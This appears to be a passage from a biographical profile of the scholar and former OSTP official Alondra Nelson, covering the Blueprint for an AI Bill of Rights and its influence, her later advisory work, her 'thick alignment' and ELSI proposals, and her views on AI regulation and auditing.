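A team produced the Blueprint, which names OSTP as its publisher. The Center for American Progress, in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, wrote that Nelson "led the drafting, public and interagency review, and adoption" of it. Nelson was a fellow there by then, so the centre had a reason to credit her generously, but her record supports the claim that she led the project. She had co-written the article that announced it, ran the division responsible for it and headed all of OSTP for most of the drafting.

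Nelson co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022. He told Tech Policy Press, in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that "a whole team of us" had worked on it for quite a while. Two other colleagues, Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer, signed the launch announcement with Nelson.

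### Too weak or too burdensome?

Civil liberties groups welcomed the principles but wanted the government to enforce them, especially on itself. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said in EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022) that the administration must make sure federal systems met its own goals. ReNika Moore of the ACLU said there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs" for the police and the security services. OSTP had written that the principles did not limit any lawful law-enforcement or intelligence activity, and that the police might need to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods.

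Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* called this exception perhaps the greatest limitation, since mistaken facial recognition can lead to false arrest. The exception changed little legally, because the Blueprint didn't bind anyone else either. But with it, the White House signaled that it expected less of the agencies that can take away people's liberty.

Business groups had the opposite worry. In its *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP on Blueprint* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition of an automated system was far too broad. It also objected to the call to give independent evaluators full access to systems, when no agreed standards for auditing AI existed. And it complained that the consultation had been closed, because the only formal request for information concerned biometrics. That was the only formal request, but OSTP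 had also gathered views in other ways. By August 2023, the Chamber had told Axios, for *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023), that making the principles mandatory for agencies would be overly burdensome.

Defenders answered the charge of weakness by pointing to OSTP's limited powers. In Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, the policy analyst Alex Engler wrote that the office's work "was never going to have teeth", because agencies do the regulating. Several were already doing so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said that lenders must explain why they refused credit even when an AI system made the decision, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had issued guidance on hiring software and disabled applicants. Engler thought agencies would write better rules for problems they knew well than the White House could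 for everything at once.

This is a good defence of publishing principles before rules, but it doesn't cover the areas where no agency was acting. Engler himself listed workplace surveillance and, most seriously, federal law enforcement. He also faulted the White House for not saying how it would coordinate the agencies or help them hire technical staff.

### Did federal agencies follow it?

*Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) examined the public records of the 15 federal departments a year after the Blueprint was published. Only five had mentioned it by name. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but much of that work had started earlier or had another cause. The Treasury, for instance, appointed an official for responsible AI because of a 2020 executive order. The paper concluded that the Blueprint had minimal impact in its first year,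 and that direct orders and public concern after the release of ChatGPT probably mattered more.

Counting mentions probably understates the effect, as Lage and colleagues acknowledged, because officials can borrow ideas from a white paper without saying so. An executive order on racial equity that Biden signed in February 2023 defined algorithmic discrimination in almost the same words as the Blueprint, as CCC noted in *Former Council Member Suresh Venkatasubramanian Featured in Article for His Role* (2023).

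The Blueprint had a bigger effect after the year they studied. In his executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, Biden told the budget office to set minimum practices for federal AI systems that affect people's rights or safety, and named the Blueprint as one source for them. The practices included testing for discrimination, giving notice and offering human review. The budget office issued binding guidance in March 2024, which made some of the Blueprint compulsory for federal agencies but not for private companies. The law firm Akin Gump had written in *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022) that new enforceable regulations were unlikely, which was a good prediction for companies at the federal level.

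President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That April, his budget office replaced the guidance with a new version that still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, keep humans overseeing it and offer people a way to appeal.

### State law

Among the states, Connecticut borrowed most clearly from the Blueprint. In 2023 it passed a law that set up a working group to recommend, among other things, an AI bill of rights based on the Blueprint, as Route Fifty reported in *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023). The group finished its work in February 2024, and many of its recommendations were already in a broad AI bill before the legislature, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview*. California's legislature also endorsed the Blueprint's principles by name in *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023) and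 promised to consider them in future laws, but the resolution imposed no duties on anyone.

Colorado went furthest, but its connection to Nelson's work is indirect. Its 2024 AI Act closely followed the Connecticut bill, according to a brief by FPF, a privacy think tank. The act required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. Colorado repealed it and passed a narrower version on May 14, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). Two weeks later, Connecticut's governor signed an AI law that sets requirements for several specific uses of AI.

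Colorado's new version drops the duty of care and the extensive risk assessments, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup*. The remaining duties look much like the Blueprint's last two principles. According to the law firm O'Melveny, companies must tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's part in it, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider. The resemblance doesn't prove that legislators took these duties from the Blueprint, since Kelley Drye also found similarities to California's recent privacy rules.

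## What has Nelson done since leaving government?

Nelson returned to the IAS in February 2023 and has since divided her time between research and advising on AI. She founded the Institute's Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab, which, according to the Institute's current profile, studies the political economy of AI, the democratic governance of research, and the cumulative impact of algorithmic systems. In March 2023 she became a distinguished senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. The Institute's profile still listed that fellowship in late 2025, but the current version does not.

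Nelson took on many other advisory posts in 2023, according to her CV on the Institute for Advanced Study's website. She became senior adviser on technology to the president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups, and co-chaired an Aspen Institute council on AI and elections.

### Advising governments on AI

In October 2023 the White House nominated Nelson to the United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her. The body's job was to propose how countries could govern AI together. The recommendations in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, included an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The members issued the report jointly, so it is hard to tell which ideas were Nelson's.

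She also spoke at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on innovation, one of a series of closed meetings in late 2023 where senators heard from executives, researchers and campaigners.

Nelson spoke at the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, in Paris in 2025, where she was also on the steering committee, and in India in 2026. At Bletchley, 28 countries signed a declaration about the risks of the most advanced AI, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that France, the 2025 host, had given those risks a lower priority and preferred to emphasise openness and innovation. Some people who worried about advanced AI disliked the change. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford complained that France wanted to race without looking at the road ahead.

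Since 2024 Nelson has been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and a separate team writes it.

### Resigning from the National Science Board

President Biden appointed Nelson to the National Science Board on October 15, 2024. The board sets policy for the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American basic research, and advises Congress and the president. She resigned on May 13, 2025, less than four months into President Trump's second term.

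In her resignation letter, which TIME published, Nelson objected that political interference was stopping the board from doing its advisory work. She wrote that staff had told the board, which oversaw the review of grant applications, that DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, could approve or reject applications that expert reviewers had already assessed.

That summer she discussed the wider loss of government experts with the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman on the podcast Reimagining the Internet, in the episode *Alondra Nelson, Biden’s Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*. She thought the worst outcome for the United States would be for expertise to go elsewhere. Some of the first professors at her institute had come from Europe because they could no longer work there.

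Nelson's next government role began in November 2025, when she joined the transition committee of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor-elect of New York City, and advised on technology policy. She had finished this work by February 2026, when she appeared on the podcast of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy.

### Thick alignment

"The alignment problem" is the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, in keeping with human values. Nelson thinks researchers in AI safety, the field that mostly works on this problem, have defined it too narrowly. She proposes "thick alignment" instead. An audience member recorded the phrase in notes on a panel, *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023), and Nelson gave a lecture on it at Oxford that October.

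She adapted the name from "thick description", a term the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's example was a boy who closes one eye. A thin description records only the eyelid's movement, but a thick one includes whether the boy was winking at a friend, had a twitch, or was mocking someone else's wink. An observer has to know something about the people involved to tell the difference.

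Nelson uses "thin alignment" to mean encoding values in an AI system by technical means. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* reports that she considers this important and difficult, but not enough. Thick alignment also involves examining what people use the system for, what its makers have to gain, and who has power over whom. She wants the people a system affects to help decide its role.

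Nelson used chatbots as an example in a conversation with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026). A company may test a chatbot on a range of inputs and find its answers reliable. Then people use it for therapy or companionship, and some become dangerously attached to it. Nelson thinks developers could have anticipated this, because turning to a chatbot for company is very human. She claims that with thick alignment people would have thought about such harms beforehand, but not that it would prevent all of them.

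Some alignment researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a system can perfectly obey the organisation that runs it and still do harm if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. The paper calls for aligning institutions as well as AI, and for "thick models of value", which would represent values and norms with more structure than a list of preferences. Nelson's complaint is therefore fair to some of the field but not all of it. The paper also aims for something engineers could build into a system, whereas thick alignment is mainly a way of studying one.

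People who put catastrophic risk first have a more serious objection. They argue that if developers cannot control a very capable AI system, knowing its social context will not make it safe, so they should solve the narrow technical problem first. Nelson doesn't ignore this danger, and the notes on her 2023 panel include extinction among the risks. But her comments to Green were mostly about how scientists had presented the danger. She said that well-meaning computer scientists had released powerful products while telling the public that AI might kill everyone, and that this had caused much of the present distrust.

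That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Her better answer is that control isn't enough, since a company can fully control a chatbot and still sell it to lonely teenagers without thinking about the consequences. Both sides can be right about this. They disagree mainly about which work deserves the most money and attention, and thick alignment gives no way to decide that.

### Lessons from the Human Genome Project

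Nelson's most specific proposal for anticipating harm draws on a precedent in genetics. When the US government began funding the Human Genome Project in 1990, it reserved 3 percent of the budget, later raised to 5 percent, for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The money supported scholars studying questions such as genetic discrimination while the science was still under way.

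In *An ELSI for AI*, published in *Science* in September 2025, Nelson argued that AI needed something similar. She began with recent harms. The parents of a 16-year-old had sued OpenAI over his suicide, a man had been hospitalized after following ChatGPT's advice to take sodium bromide, and another man had reportedly spent more than two days in jail because of a mistaken facial recognition match. She acknowledged that nobody had good data on how often AI fails, or how its failures compare with its successes.

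Her proposal is to build ethics research into AI development, fund it steadily, involve communities, and gather rigorous evidence. She told Green that the genetics programme had shown its value when a Chinese researcher edited the genes of human embryos. The programme did not prevent the experiment, but scientists around the world condemned it almost at once because they had been discussing the ethics for years. By contrast, people are still arguing about who is responsible when a chatbot is linked to a suicide.

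This is a modest claim for the programme, and the comparison with AI has weak points. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025), a sympathetic commentary, notes that most people can picture DNA as a code and gene editing as snipping. The important choices in AI, such as what a system should optimise for, happen in mathematics that few people can follow. The commentary also names private control and the speed of development as obstacles. Private control seems to be the biggest problem for the funding model, because a government can set aside part of its own research budget but not part of a company's.

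Nelson recognises that the genome project was less commercial than AI, but she argues that companies should involve the public to protect their own reputations, even without a law. As for the difficulty of the mathematics, she thinks people are kept from taking part in large part because they are told AI is too complex for them. People can judge what an AI system does to them without understanding how it works, but that helps less when the choice is between two mathematical definitions of fairness.

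### The Paris speech

On February 10, 2025, Nelson spoke at a dinner that President Emmanuel Macron gave for the Paris summit at the Élysée Palace. She had about three minutes. Her remarks, published as *Three Fallacies* (2025), rejected three common beliefs about AI:

- The purpose of AI is efficiency and scale. Nelson replied that these are things AI can do, while its purpose should be to benefit people.
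- Countries must choose between safety and progress, or between rights and innovation. She called these false choices.
- AI will inevitably bring great public benefits. She said that governments and civil society had to work for those benefits.

US Vice President JD Vance attended the dinner. The next day he told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned other countries against regulating AI too tightly. Sixty nations agreed to the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

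Vance and Nelson disagree most directly about the second belief. People who favour lighter regulation say that rules take time and money, and that a country which adopts them may lose to one that doesn't. Nelson replied in Paris that environmental standards had led to the catalytic converter and that aviation rules had made aircraft safer. She developed the argument in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative* (2025), where she calls governance an essential component of innovation. She is not hostile to the technology. Her *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) is subtitled "Focus on Its Possibilities, Not Its Perils".

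Her examples show that a good rule can prompt an invention, but they don't show that rules have no downsides. Catalytic converters made cars more expensive, a trade-off that most people now think was worth it for the cleaner air. Nelson put her case more carefully to Zuckerman a few months after the speech, when she said that societies make trade-offs all the time and sometimes get them wrong. She argued that AI is not so unusual that governments have to give up safety altogether to get innovation.

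She also made a commercial argument to Green. Companies need people to adopt their products, and she thought they would struggle in countries where at least half the public distrusts AI. She added that some companies quietly want common rules, so that careful firms do not lose out to careless ones. Her second point is more persuasive, since people often use products they distrust.

### Is the Trump administration deregulating AI?

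Nelson also disputes that the Trump administration has left AI alone. Her article "The Mirage of AI Deregulation" appeared in *Science* on January 15, 2026, and she explained it a week later at Data & Society's online event *One Year Later* (2026).

She agreed that the administration had weakened the agencies that used to police AI, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had looked at discrimination by hiring tools. But she argued that the administration was also steering AI more forcefully than its predecessors, in ways people don't usually call regulation. It had taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and was using export controls and trade policy to manage the supply of chips and minerals. It was deciding which foreign researchers could get visas and which research got federal money, and was trying to stop states from passing their own AI laws. She called this a "rearrangement"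 of regulation.

Her concern is accountability. An agency that writes a formal rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and defend the result in court. When the president's staff negotiate a share in a company, the public may hear about it only afterwards. Nelson said that the newer methods had no public notice, comment period or judicial review. That claim was too sweeping, because federal courts had already ruled against many of Trump's tariffs in 2025. Still, she is right that outsiders have much less chance to influence a private deal than a proposed rule.

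Nelson said that less government might be better in some cases, but that government should always be accountable. An advocate of light regulation could accept the points above and go further than Nelson, concluding that the government should stop interfering in these ways too.

### Manifestos and policy

On October 22, 2026, Nelson gave a talk about who gets to define the future. It appeared as Hendrix and Tucker (2026), *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson*. She had been studying manifestos by technology investors and executives for about 18 months, as part of a project on the stories people tell about AI.

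Her main example was *What Happened to the Future*, a manifesto by Founders Fund, the venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel. In it, the firm cites a 1958 design for a nuclear-powered car and Arthur C. Clarke's prediction of commercial space flights, and asks why neither came about. In Nelson's reading, the firm's answer is that people lost their nerve.

Nelson described public policy as another way to imagine the future. City officials who require sidewalks and allow shops below apartments, for instance, are picturing a place where people walk to the corner store and meet their neighbours. The difference, she said, is that a policy usually needs public agreement, through hearings and comments, and that governments can revise it. She suggested numbering policies like software versions to show that the work is never finished.

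Stewart-Weeks (2026), an Australian policy adviser, put the contrast more strongly in *Manifestos, policy and who owns the future*, calling manifestos a form of manipulation and policy, at its best, a form of imagination. That is generous to policy, which can also be secretive, as Nelson had complained Trump's was. The example she chose, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had no legal force and set out a future its authors wanted, so it has a good deal in common with a manifesto. But OSTP consulted people before publishing it, which Founders Fund had no obligation to do.

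In the talk, Nelson again questioned whose predictions about technology people take seriously, a theme of her early work on Afrofuturism. She told Zuckerman that the futures now being proposed "aren't big enough" because they leave out equality and justice.

### Auditing AI

*Auditing AI*, which MIT Press published in April 2026, deals with the more practical question of how anyone can find out whether an AI system works and treats people fairly. Nelson wrote it with ten others, who call themselves the Marquand House Collective after the house in Princeton where they spent a week on the first draft. They include computer scientists, journalists, social scientists and a historian of technology. The book is a primer for general readers and doesn't present new research.

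An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an automated system, often by outsiders, to find out whether it causes harm or treats people unfairly. Nelson described the process to Reimagining the Internet. Auditors first ask what the system is for, which its owners often haven't settled. A benefits office might want both to reach more people and to reduce fraud, and a program that does well at one may do badly at the other. The auditors then choose a standard for the system and work out what data they need. They test whether the system does its job and whether its effects on people are acceptable. They have to repeat the audit regularly because developers keep changing their systems, so earlier results may no longer hold.

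One case in the book dates from the late twentieth century, when lawyers and community activists in and around New York City, including on Long Island, tested whether landlords and developers discriminated by race. In these audits, a white couple and a Black couple ask about the same housing, and the auditors compare how each couple is treated. Auditors don't need access to the landlord's files or private thoughts. People can test software in the same way, by submitting applications that differ in only one respect and comparing the decisions.

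Zuckerman pointed out that audits like these are adversarial, since the landlord would rather not be tested. Nelson agreed that they can be, but compared auditing to going to the gym, something companies should do regularly for their own good. This approach works for companies that want to know their faults. To audit others, auditors need a legal right to the data or a method that doesn't require the company's cooperation, like the one used in the housing audits. Nelson had learned this at the SSRC, where researchers waited many months for data that Facebook had agreed to share.

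### Honors

Nelson has been honored for both her scholarship and her work in government. In 2020, before she joined the White House, the National Academy of Medicine elected her as a member, and so did the American Philosophical Society and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Election to the National Academy of Medicine is unusual for a scholar with no medical or science degree, and suggests that medical researchers took her work on health and genetics seriously.

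Nelson's later awards are mostly for policy work. *Nature* named her one of ten people who shaped science in 2022, for her influence on science and technology policy. TIME put her on its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023, citing her work on AI policy in the public interest. The NAACP and the Archewell Foundation gave her their Digital Civil Rights Award in 2025 for advancing civil rights in technology policy. In 2026 she received the Miles Conrad Award, a lifetime achievement award from the National Information Standards Organization, which develops standards for libraries and publishers.

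Nelson has received two other honours for research that connects social science with technology. In 2023, the Technical University of Munich gave her its first Friedrich Schiedel Prize for "field-building contributions" in this area. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, made her a Senior Fellow in its AI2050 programme, which funds research on how AI can benefit society by 2050.

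### Forthcoming work

Nelson will give the Gifford Lectures at the University of Edinburgh in 2027 and publish them as a book. The Scottish judge Adam Gifford left money in the 1880s for public lectures on natural theology, and the series now covers science and philosophy more broadly. Nelson is also editing a collection, *The Future of Science Is Civic*, with Elizabeth Good Christopherson, who runs the Rita Allen Foundation. Johns Hopkins University Press plans to publish it in 2027. Nelson's history of science policy under Obama and Biden, which began as the book on Obama's OSTP, was still in progress in late 2025.
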